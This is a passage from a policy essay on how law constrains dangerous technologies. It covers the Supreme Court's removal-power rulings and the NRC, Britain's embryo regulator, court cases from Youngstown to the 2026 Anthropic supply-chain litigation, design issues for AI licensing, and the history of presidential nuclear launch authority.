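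In a dissent joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, Justice Sonia Sotomayor listed nuclear energy first among the subjects that Congress and presidents had insulated from partisan politics. She argued that the Constitution does not mention such removals and leaves the question to the elected branches. She also pointed out that the other protections depend on the protection against removal. A rule on party balance means little if a president can dismiss the other party's members and leave their seats empty. By the time of the ruling, the FTC had only two commissioners, both Republicans.

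Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with Roberts but worried about the result. Congress might never have given these agencies so much power if it had known that presidents would control that power. To take it back, Congress would probably need two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto. The end of the legislative veto in 1983 left Congress in a similar position.

The court ruled five to four the same day in *Trump v. Cook* that Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, could stay in office while she fought her dismissal. Trump had accused her of committing mortgage fraud before she took office, which she denies. The court held that Federal Reserve governors may still be protected from removal without cause and are entitled to notice and a hearing. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) explains that the exception rests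 on the history of the first national banks, which Congress had kept free of presidential control. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who dissented, saw "serious tension" between the two rulings.

The exception is hard to justify by the harm political interference could do. A president who wants lower interest rates before an election can damage the economy, but one who wants faster reactor licenses could contribute to a meltdown. If the exception depends instead on founding-era history, probably no regulator of a modern technology will qualify.

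### What this means for the NRC

The ruling decided only the FTC's case, but its reasoning almost certainly covers the NRC, which also writes binding rules and enforces them. In June 2025, Trump had already dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic NRC commissioner whose term ran until 2029. No president had dismissed an NRC commissioner before. A spokeswoman said that organizations work better when their leaders are "rowing in the same direction", according to WBHM's *President Trump fires a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. Hanson called the dismissal illegal but did not challenge it, as Morgan Lewis' *With a New Chair and Full Commission* (2026) notes.

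Three weeks earlier, Trump had ordered the NRC to rewrite its regulations within 18 months and set the same limit for decisions on applications for new reactors. By September 2026 the rewrite covered 47 regulations, according to a letter from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) that asked the agency to justify the changes. The NRC also lost more than 500 of its roughly 2,800 staff in 2025.

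Some of the new procedures weaken the separation that Congress made in 1974:

- The White House must approve significant draft rules before the public sees them, and the president settles any disagreement.
- In January 2026 the Energy Department dropped its own rule that radiation exposure must be "as low as reasonably achievable", partly to advance talks with the NRC about loosening its standards. In July the NRC proposed to drop the principle too.
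- In October the NRC finalized a rule that lets companies applying for commercial licenses use test data from reactor projects run by the Energy Department and the Department of War. Applicants must still show that their own design meets the NRC's requirements, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026).
- In November the NRC announced a rule that would focus its independent committee of safety experts on new designs and other important issues, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026).

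There are arguments for each change. Reusing good test data saves time, and the expert committee probably should not spend its time on routine matters. Some scientists also think the old radiation rule requires expensive precautions against doses too small to matter. Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman since January, told lawmakers in April that the agency was not under attack (Portuondo, 2026, *'Not under attack'*). But Stein's reassurance that the NRC has several internal layers of independence relied partly on the expert committee reviewing all licensing decisions, and the scope of that review is now narrowing.

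The Regulatory Review's *The End of NRC Independence and the Future of Nuclear Safety* (2026) argues that accidents have become more likely unless someone else compensates for the NRC's lost independence. That is plausible, although nobody can measure it yet. The safety statutes still bind the NRC, courts can still set aside an unlawful license, and insurers can charge more for a plant they distrust. Presidential control has not always made the agency faster. The commissioners were ready to publish a draft rule on fusion energy in May 2025, but it was still under White House review the following February.

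### An American AI agency

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked a Senate subcommittee to create an agency that would license the most capable AI models and could revoke those licenses. That September, Senators Blumenthal and Hawley proposed an independent oversight body with licensing powers. A bill from Senator Michael Bennet would have created a five-member commission for digital platforms, including their use of AI. Congress enacted none of these proposals. It could still create such a body, within constitutional limits on licensing AI models, but presidents could now dismiss its leaders at will.

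This matters for AI because the federal government also buys the technology and wants American companies to stay ahead of China's. In 1974 Congress dealt with a similar conflict by assigning promotion and safety to different agencies, but today a president could direct both. The ruling does not weaken the FRONTIER Act, because the act gives its emergency powers to the secretary of commerce, whom presidents could always dismiss. But a president who favored a company could tell the secretary not to use those powers.

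The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists designs that remain open to Congress, including requiring a minimum number of commissioners to be present or requiring more than a simple majority to act. Suppose a commission that licenses reactors has five members, three of them from the president's party, and needs four votes to act. The president's party cannot approve a reactor alone, and if the president dismisses the other two members, the commission cannot approve anything.

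For AI models that companies may release without permission, the same rule has the opposite effect. Two commissioners could prevent the agency from stopping a dangerous model, and a president could disable the agency completely by leaving two seats empty. Voting rules can therefore replace some of the lost protection only if Congress requires companies to get approval before they release a model.

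Congress could also create an agency inside the legislative branch. Roberts distinguished enforcement from work of an "investigative and informative nature", which may do no more than help Congress legislate. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026) interprets the opinion as leaving room for legislative agencies that the president does not control. Such an agency could test AI models and report the results to Congress and the public. It could not refuse a license or fine anyone, but it would give legislators information independent of the companies and the White House.

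### Britain's fertility regulator

Britain's Parliament can protect a regulator in any way it chooses, but it can also abolish that regulator. In 1982, four years after the birth of the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilization, the government asked the philosopher Mary Warnock to lead an inquiry into the new techniques. Her committee included doctors, lawyers and a theologian. Its 1984 report recommended a licensing authority and a ban on keeping research embryos alive for more than 14 days. Three members opposed embryo research altogether. Anyone could check whether a laboratory had obeyed the 14-day limit, although the limit did not settle the moral status of an embryo.

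Parliament took six more years to act. In 1985 the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 in favor of a bill to ban embryo research, but the bill ran out of time. Medical bodies set up a voluntary licensing scheme while they waited, and used it to show that the research could be controlled. In 1990 the Commons supported the research by 364 to 193, and the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act became law.

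The Act made it a crime to create or keep a human embryo outside the body without a license from a new regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority. Unlike the American guidelines on recombinant DNA, the rule covered private clinics as well as public laboratories. To guard against capture, Parliament required that the authority's chair not be a doctor or a scientist in the field, and that these professionals make up at least a third of the other members but fewer than half. The health secretary appoints the members but can dismiss them only on limited grounds, such as unfitness or long absence. The government could still try to abolish the authority itself, and in 2010 it proposed doing so and moving the work elsewhere. It gave up the plan only after a public consultation.

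Mitochondrial donation tested the arrangement. Mitochondria supply a cell with energy and carry a little of their own DNA. A woman with faulty mitochondria can pass on a fatal disease, which doctors try to prevent by using healthy mitochondria from another woman's egg. Girls born this way can pass the change to their own children. The authority organized scientific reviews and a public consultation, but it could not license the treatment until Parliament approved it. In February 2015 the Commons approved it by 382 votes to 128 and the House of Lords by 280 to 48. The authority then waited for another safety review before it licensed a single clinic, in Newcastle, in 2017. It approved patients one at a time. In July 2025 the Newcastle team reported eight births.

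Parliament decided whether to permit the treatment, and the specialists decided when it was safe enough and for whom. Some members complained that the process was rushed, because the Commons debate lasted only 90 minutes and they could not amend the regulations. But the safety reviews had begun in 2011, and no clinic could start until the specialists judged the treatment safe enough. In the United States, Congress added a clause to a spending law in December 2015 that stopped the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for such treatments, and it has renewed the clause repeatedly.

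## Courts

Anyone harmed by a regulator's decision can ask a court to set it aside if it breaks the law. Lawyers call this judicial review, and in the United States it also covers presidential orders and acts of Congress. But a court has to wait for somebody to bring a case and cannot open an inquiry itself, even if its judges are worried about a technology.

### What a court needs before it can act

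A plaintiff in an American federal court must have standing, which means a real injury that the defendant caused and that the court can do something about. Some law must forbid what the defendant did. The court must also be able to order a remedy, such as money for past harm or an injunction, an order to do or stop doing something.

Plaintiffs have difficulty establishing standing to sue over a catastrophe that has not happened. In 2008 two men sued in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, fearing it might create a black hole and destroy the Earth. A federal appeals court rejected the suit in August 2010, when the collider had already been running at high energy for months. The court held that a speculative fear of future harm is not an injury, and that American agencies did not control the collider. The collider was safe, as physicists had said, but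 plaintiffs with a better-founded fear would also have had to show a credible threat to themselves.

Secrecy makes standing even harder to prove. In February 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law, by five votes to four, because the lawyers and journalists who brought it could not show that the government would intercept their calls. Snowden's leak that June included an order for the phone records of a Verizon company's customers, including the American Civil Liberties Union. The group sued, and in May 2015 an appeals court ruled that Congress had never authorized the bulk collection of phone records, which had gone on for more than 13 years.

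Courts usually act late, and appeals can add years. The main exception is the preliminary injunction, which preserves the existing situation until the court can decide the case. To get one, a plaintiff generally has to show that it will probably win, that it would otherwise suffer harm that money cannot repair, and that the order would serve the public interest.

A technology that needs official permission is much easier to challenge in court, because a judge can review the government's decision to issue the permit. If a company needs no permit, a worried neighbor has to find some other law that the company is breaking.

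### Truman and the steel mills

In April 1952, during the Korean War, American steelworkers were about to strike. President Truman feared a shortage of weapons and ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills. The companies sued. On June 2, less than two months later, the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that the seizure was unlawful, and Truman returned the mills.

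Justice Robert Jackson agreed with the result and wrote a separate opinion that later courts have relied on more than the main one. He sorted presidential actions into three categories:

- When Congress has authorized the action, the president has the most power, because the president's own authority is added to whatever Congress can delegate.
- When Congress has neither authorized nor forbidden it, the president can rely only on the powers the Constitution gives the office. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", because the president and Congress may share authority or it may be unclear who has it.
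- When the action goes against the will of Congress, the president's power is "at its lowest ebb". A court can uphold the action only if the Constitution puts the matter beyond Congress's control.

Jackson put the seizure in the last category. Congress had provided other ways to deal with strikes, and in 1947 it had considered and rejected a power to seize factories.

The category in which Congress has said nothing is important for AI. If a president ordered a private company to stop training a model, and no statute dealt with the subject, judges could not compare the order with a decision by Congress. Congress's failure to legislate on a technology therefore also makes it harder for courts to restrain the president.

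### Reactors and engineered organisms

*Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1971) was about whether the commission had to consider harms other than radiation when it licensed a reactor. The National Environmental Policy Act, in force since January 1970, required federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major decisions. The commission's rules let its licensing boards ignore these effects unless someone raised them, and left water pollution to other agencies. Opponents of a plant on Chesapeake Bay in Maryland worried about the hot water it would release.

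The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court that hears many cases about federal agencies, ruled for the opponents. It held that the commission had to weigh the environmental costs itself, and said the existing rules made "a mockery of the Act". The commission did not appeal, and reactor licensing nearly stopped for about a year and a half while it changed its procedures. The Calvert Cliffs plant still opened, in 1975, because the law required the commission to consider the harm but allowed it to grant the license anyway.

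The D.C. Circuit went further in a case about the Vermont Yankee reactor. It set aside a rule on nuclear waste because the commission had relied heavily on one official's short statement and had not let opponents question him. In 1978 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the ruling. It held that judges cannot demand more procedures than Congress or the Constitution requires, and that Congress had chosen to try nuclear power. In 1983 it added that courts should be at their "most deferential" when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science.

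Judges have good reason for this deference, since they know less about reactors than the agency does. But as a result, courts examine the most uncertain predictions least closely. The D.C. Circuit's doubts about waste were also reasonable, and the United States still has no permanent place for its spent fuel. In 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to defer substantially to agencies on environmental studies too, which makes another decision like *Calvert Cliffs* less likely.

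The same environmental law delayed the first release of engineered bacteria. Scientists at the University of California had altered a common bacterium so that it no longer helped frost form on crops, and in 1983 NIH approved their plan to spray it on a potato field. The activist Jeremy Rifkin and his group, the Foundation on Economic Trends, sued. In *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985), the D.C. Circuit upheld an injunction against the test because NIH had not seriously studied whether the bacteria might spread. The court lifted a broader injunction that had stopped NIH from approving any other release.

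The field tests took place in April 1987, after more review, and did no known harm. The delay was modest, and worth accepting to check an organism that nobody could have recalled. But the injunction did not cover private companies. In 1985 a company working on similar bacteria injected them into trees on its roof in Oakland without a permit. The Environmental Protection Agency later found out and fined the company.

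A court can also change the default rules for a whole technology by interpreting an old law. In 2018 the European Court of Justice held that a 2001 directive on genetically modified organisms covered crops made with newer gene-editing methods, because these methods lacked the long safety record of older ones. Developers therefore needed approval before planting such crops. In December 2025 EU governments and the European Parliament provisionally agreed to exempt many of them. The agreement let elected bodies decide a question that the directive had not clearly settled.

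### The hydrogen bomb and encryption

Courts have treated attempts to control information differently because the First Amendment protects speech, especially against prior restraint, in which the government blocks speech before it is published.

In 1979 *The Progressive*, a small magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had used public sources and interviews, but the information was still restricted data under the Atomic Energy Act. In *United States v. Progressive*, Judge Robert Warren halted publication. He reasoned that delaying an article would do less damage than a mistake that might lead to "thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

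The injunction lasted about six months. In September a newspaper in the same city published a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, that contained much of the same information as the magazine's article. The government dropped the case the next day, and the magazine ran the article in November. No appeals court decided whether the government can constitutionally restrict information that a citizen worked out independently. Warren's order bound only the people in the case, and several others had already found the same sources.

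*Bernstein v. Department of Justice* concerned an encryption program that Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, had written and wanted to publish. The State Department classed such software as a weapon, so he would have needed a license to put the code where foreigners could read it. He sued in 1995. A district court ruled for him, and in 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, agreed by two votes to one. The panel treated the source code as speech because programmers use code to explain ideas to one another. It held that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint because they gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline and did not let applicants appeal to a court.

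The Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion so that more judges could hear the case, but the government relaxed its rules in January 2000 before they could. The opinion is not binding, although another appeals court also held that year that source code is protected speech. Strong encryption now protects bank payments and private messages, and also hides some criminals from the police. Most people would probably accept that tradeoff, but they might not if the code could help someone make a pathogen.

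### Anthropic v. Department of War

In 2026, one court restrained the government in a dispute about AI, while another sided with the government in the same dispute. Anthropic's terms for military users of Claude prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon finds and attacks targets without a person's decision. The Department of War accepted such limits when it gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

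That fall, the department told the company to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. It said Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and existing law did not address the surveillance that AI had made possible.

On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Lin pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential. Anthropic publicly refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that companies doing business with the military could no longer do any business with Anthropic. OpenAI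 reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*.

Hegseth signed the formal designations on March 3, under two laws meant to keep compromised technology out of government systems. Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9, because all challenges under the later law must go to the D.C. Circuit.

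| | Law passed in 2010–11 (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Law passed in 2018 (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct creates a risk? | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What might they do? | Sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a national security system | Sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a covered product so as to deny or disrupt its use |
| Which court heard the case? | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
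| Early ruling | March 26: Lin suspended the designation | April 8: the court refused to suspend it |
| Main ruling | August 27: for Anthropic | September 25: for the government, 2–1 |

#### Judge Lin's ruling

Lin's March injunction also suspended the president's order and Hegseth's ban on dealing with Anthropic. In August she ruled for the company on nearly every claim:

- The government had punished Anthropic for criticizing it in public, which violated the First Amendment. Its own memorandum complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".
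- The 2010–11 law covers hidden sabotage, while Anthropic had openly insisted on contract terms. The company could not change or shut down a model after delivering it, and the department tested each new model before using it.
- The department had not explained to Congress which milder measures it had considered, as the law requires. The official who wrote the risk assessment was also negotiating the contract. On March 4, the day after the designation, he told Anthropic that they were "very close" to a deal.
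- Anthropic had received no notice or chance to respond before the government acted, and the government had not shown that it was too urgent to wait.

The government admitted that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic. But Lin rejected the claim that Trump had violated the separation of powers. She cited *Youngstown* and found that Anthropic had not shown that Trump's order clearly exceeded his powers.

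Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objects that Lin underestimated the uncertainty the military faces when an essential AI supplier keeps control over lawful uses. Thayer had filed a brief for the government in the D.C. Circuit. The concern is legitimate, because an army needs to know what its equipment will do. Under Lin's ruling, the department could still address it simply by buying from another company.

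#### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

When the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation in April, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld the designation. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) relies on the fact that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, which had refused some government requests. A dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation had also left the department unsure whether the model would work when needed.

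Anthropic argued that Congress was worried about hostile actors. The majority replied that the 2018 definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority was not persuaded by the company's inability to alter a delivered model, because the department would need newer versions. It also found that any mistake over advance notice was harmless, since Anthropic later had a chance to respond and did not change Hegseth's mind.

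The majority based its free speech reasoning on the timing of the department's action. In a passage that Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces, the majority noted that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years while the department gave it more work. The department acted only after the company refused a contract term.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" together with the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and concluded that the law covers subversive acts carried out by deception. The majority instead took it to mean skillfully arranging or controlling something, whatever the motive, according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in court. Henderson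 did not decide the free speech question, but she warned that the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's terms or risk the same label.

The wording of the 2018 law gives the majority some support, because "any person" is plainly broader than "an adversary". But nearly every software company skillfully controls how its product works, so the majority's definition would bring nearly all of them under the law. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that Congress's debates also point to a narrower meaning. At the hearing in May, Rao called AI "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That worry applies to every AI developer, and the government had conceded in Lin's court that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other models.

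#### How both rulings can stand

Bot Mutiny reports that the D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower law. The department may therefore exclude Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' work on them. Lin's ruling still prevents the government from enforcing the president's order across other agencies or from stopping military contractors from using Claude in unrelated business.

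The two decisions on free speech are harder to reconcile, since both courts considered the same few weeks of events. They applied different tests. Lin asked whether Anthropic's criticism was a substantial motive, then required the government to prove that it would have done the same without that criticism. The D.C. Circuit required Anthropic to prove that its speech had caused the exclusion. The burden of proof can matter as much here as it does in licensing a reactor.

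Both disputes are unresolved. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would grant it. The government appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, which paused that appeal to wait for the D.C. Circuit's decision.

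No judge was asked to decide whether AI should be used to watch Americans or choose human targets. Only a contract barred those uses of Claude, and the department could look for a supplier with fewer restrictions. Congress would have to pass a law to make the limits apply to every supplier.

### The suit to halt frontier AI

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofit groups, including Public Citizen, asked a state court in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the complaint cites cyberattacks by AI systems and the companies' own warnings that the technology might destroy humanity.

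The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the complaint alleges that five practices are unlawful, including recursive self-improvement and the development of superintelligence.

The plaintiffs face several obstacles:

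- Since 2004 a private plaintiff has needed to show that the practice cost it money or property. The California Supreme Court made this easier in 2023, when it let a medical association sue over staff time it had spent opposing an insurer's policy.
- To prove that a practice is "unlawful", the plaintiffs need another law that it violates, and no California statute bans the development of very capable AI. They could call it "unfair" instead, but that standard is vague.
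- California judges may decline to use this law when doing so would require them to make complicated economic policy. Freezing a major industry would probably qualify.
- A judge would have to define which models the order covered, decide when it should end and check that five companies were obeying it. Developers outside the case could continue.
- The companies can argue that a ban on new models restricts speech or conflicts with federal law.

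The court will probably not grant the freeze. The executives' warnings help show that the danger is serious, but they do not make building the technology illegal. The suit could still be useful. If it survives the first attempts to dismiss it, the plaintiffs could demand internal documents and question executives under oath, which the House Democrats who sent OpenAI 23 questions in August could not do.

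### What a licensing law for AI would need

If Congress required licenses for AI models, developers would probably challenge the law under the First Amendment. The Supreme Court has not decided whether an AI model or its output is speech. In 2025, at an early stage of a suit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's words as protected speech. A person wrote Bernstein's program, and others could read it. A model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, come out of training, and nobody can read them in the same way. The argument for protecting weights is therefore weaker, though researchers who publish them for others to study would have a better case.

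The purpose of the license would matter too, because courts are more lenient toward rules about what code does than toward rules about the ideas it expresses. In 2001 a federal appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was partly speech, but upheld an order against posting it because the order targeted the program's function. On similar grounds, a court might uphold a license that depended on whether a model could attack a power grid, but it would almost certainly strike down one that depended on the model's political opinions.

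If courts treated the license as censorship, they might not allow the default that makes nuclear licensing effective, which is that a reactor can't operate until the applicant shows it is safe. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censors, the Supreme Court instead put the burden on the censor, who had to decide quickly, go to court to stop a film and prove there that the law allowed the ban. In 2002 the Court relaxed these rules for permits unrelated to the content of speech, such as permits for events in a park, but officials still need clear standards and applicants must be able to go to court. AI developers would argue for the film rules, and the government would argue for something closer to the park rules.

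Even requiring companies to publish information can raise constitutional problems. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. A requirement to report whether an AI model can help make a nerve agent is probably easier to defend, because the information is more factual.

Administrative law would add requirements of its own:

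- Congress would have to authorize the licenses clearly. Since 2022 the Supreme Court has demanded clear authority for agency decisions of great economic and political importance, and since 2024 judges have no longer deferred to an agency's interpretation of an ambiguous statute.
- The agency would normally have to publish its proposed rules, consider comments and give reasons that fit the evidence.
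- It would have to tell a company why it planned to refuse or revoke a license, and let the company respond first unless there was a real emergency.
- It might have to seek some fines in a federal court with a jury, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that the financial regulator could not impose fines for fraud through its own judges.

The Anthropic rulings show why the law should define an emergency. Lin required specific evidence that the government could not wait, while the D.C. Circuit accepted the department's claim of urgency and allowed the hearing to come afterward. The FRONTIER Act's deadlines and quick hearings would leave less room for such disagreement.

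Legislators would also have to choose a threshold for deciding which models need a license. One based on computing power, like the one in the FRONTIER Act, is fairly easy to defend in court because companies and officials can measure computing power, but it is only a rough guide to danger. A threshold based on dangerous abilities is closer to the law's purpose, but it depends on tests that experts may dispute and gives officials the kind of discretion that the judges distrusted in Bernstein's case.

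## The president's authority to launch nuclear weapons

In 1952 the Supreme Court took less than two months to rule against President Truman's seizure of the steel mills, which is fast for a court. A nuclear missile fired from Russia would reach the United States in about 30 minutes, and nobody can recall an American missile after launch. The American procedure for ordering a nuclear strike therefore does not involve judges, committees or votes.

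Only the president can order the use of any of the nearly 4,000 weapons in the stockpile, and the president does not have to consult anyone first. This power is known as sole authority. The Congressional Research Service bases it on the president's constitutional role as commander in chief. Brookings' *Reference Sheet on Nuclear Command and Control* (2020) says it also reflects statutes. One provision, dating from the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, lets the president order weapons delivered to the military for any use the president considers necessary for national defense.

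### If the military detects an attack

Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, describes the procedure in detail. If Russia launched missiles from its own territory, it would go roughly like this:

- Satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines almost at once and alert command centers in Colorado, Nebraska and the Pentagon. By some estimates, 250 separate systems support the president's decision, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).
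- Within minutes, warning teams judge how likely the attack is to be real, and officers bring the president into an emergency conference. Radar can confirm the missiles about 10 minutes after launch.
- The head of Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, explains the prepared options. A military aide who is always near the president carries a copy in a briefcase called the "football". The president can choose an option, ask for a different one, wait, or ignore all the advice. Analysts estimate that less than 10 minutes would be available for the decision.
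- The president gives the order to the Pentagon's command center and proves his or her identity with a code from a card called the "biscuit". The code shows only that the order comes from the president.
- The command center can send out the order in about a minute. Launch crews check its codes against sealed copies in their safes. Land-based missiles can take off about two minutes after the crews receive the order, and submarine missiles about 15 minutes after.

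Missiles from a submarine near the American coast might arrive in half the time. Ronald Reagan wrote in his memoirs that he would have had six minutes to respond to a "blip on a radar scope", and wondered how anyone could reason at such a moment.

### If the president acts first

The president can also order a strike when nobody has attacked, following nearly the same steps but without a deadline. Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that he would have asked why the president was considering nuclear weapons and would have brought other officials into the conversation.

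Officers must refuse an unlawful order. Under the law of armed conflict, a strike must be militarily necessary, distinguish between military targets and civilians, and not harm civilians out of proportion to its military purpose. But only a few senior officers would know enough to apply these tests. A crew in an underground bunker would not know why the order had come and would presume that it was lawful. Five crews of two officers control each squadron of 50 missiles, and any two crews can launch them, even if the other three refuse.

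A refusal by the head of Strategic Command would have more effect, because it could give other officials time to change the president's mind. But the president could dismiss that officer and give the order to a successor. The Congressional Research Service thinks that doubts about an order's legality would more likely lead to consultation and a revised order than to a refusal.

The law also permits more in wartime. Greg Weaver, a former nuclear planner for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Knight-Boyle he thought a strike that would kill 7 million Russian civilians could be lawful if the military could show that it would save 170 million Americans. Weaver worries more about a president who becomes erratic during a war than about one who suddenly goes mad in peacetime.

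Officials have sometimes improvised a check. In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger, alarmed by President Nixon's behavior, told military officials to come to him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger if Nixon ordered a launch. In January 2021 General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told officers to call him if they received such an order from President Trump. Officers had no legal duty to wait for Schlesinger's or Milley's approval. These instructions may have been prudent, but they depended on unelected officials being wiser than the president, and the public learned of them only later.

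### How the president came to have this power

Truman had little to do with the order to bomb Hiroshima. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, drafted it, and the secretary of war and George Marshall, the army chief of staff, approved it. Groves later described Truman's part as "noninterference". On August 10, 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Groves reported that a third bomb would be ready within about a week. Marshall replied that nobody was to drop it on Japan "without express authority from the President". Truman told his cabinet that killing another 100,000 people was too horrible to think about.

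In 1948 the military wanted custody of the bombs. Truman refused because he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" to decide when to drop one. That September, the National Security Council adopted a policy that the decision belonged to the president. Truman wanted to make it harder to use the bomb again. Speed was not the reason for the policy, since the air force in the late 1940s expected to need 40 to 45 days to get ready for a nuclear war.

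The Soviet bomb, which came a year later, made speed more important. Feaver (2017), in *Use of Nuclear Weapons Authority*, calls the resulting problem the "always/never dilemma". The weapons must always work when the president orders their use and must never go off otherwise. If only the president can give the order, an enemy might prevent retaliation by destroying Washington, but letting commanders act alone risks one of them starting a war by mistake.

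President Eisenhower accepted some of the second risk. In 1956 he authorized air defense forces to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking the United States. By 1959 he had also given certain commanders advance permission to respond to a major attack if they could not reach him in time. McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's national security adviser, warned in 1961 that a subordinate could start a "thermonuclear holocaust" on his own initiative, but Kennedy left the instructions in place. Other standing orders called for a full nuclear attack on both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States, even if only one of those countries was responsible. President Johnson changed these orders in 1968. The last known advance permission ended in 1992.

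The government did not officially confirm Eisenhower's instructions until it declassified documents in 1998. At a House hearing in 1976, a retired vice admiral said he seriously doubted that Eisenhower had given any such permission. So for about 40 years, Congress could not publicly debate one of the most dangerous powers a president had ever delegated.

Permissive action links, coded locks that prevent anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code, made it easier to keep control in Washington. In 1962 Kennedy ordered them for American nuclear weapons in Europe, where an ally's troops or an invading army might have seized one. The military resisted at first, partly because a faulty lock could disable a weapon in a crisis. Missile submarines did not all have similar controls until 1997. The locks protect well against thieves and rogue officers, but they do not restrain the president,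 because the codes go out with the launch order.

### Civilian control without legislative control

In November 2017, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee held the first hearing on launch authority by any congressional committee since 1976, according to the Arms Control Association's *Senate Examines Launch Authority*. Kehler testified that American nuclear forces are under "strict civilian control". Senator Ben Cardin, the committee's senior Democrat, said there were "no checks" on the president's authority. Both statements are correct, and both appear in the committee's transcript, *Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2019).

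Truman's policy and the coded locks strengthened civilian control, under which the military obeys an elected leader. They gave Congress no part in the decision, as legislative control would by requiring the leader to get its agreement. If a president ordered an unprovoked nuclear strike and every officer obeyed, the strike would be consistent with civilian control.

### Did the bomb enlarge the whole presidency?

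The American historian Garry Wills argues in *Bomb Power* (2010) that the bomb increased the president's power in much more than nuclear war. He thinks presidents learned from the Manhattan Project how to run large programs in secret, and that the constant danger of attack put the country on a permanent war footing. Americans came to see the president as everyone's commander in chief, although the Constitution makes the president commander only of the armed forces.

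Wills is convincing about secrecy. Congress paid for the first bomb without knowing what it was, created a special legal category for nuclear secrets, and then did not learn of Eisenhower's instructions for decades.

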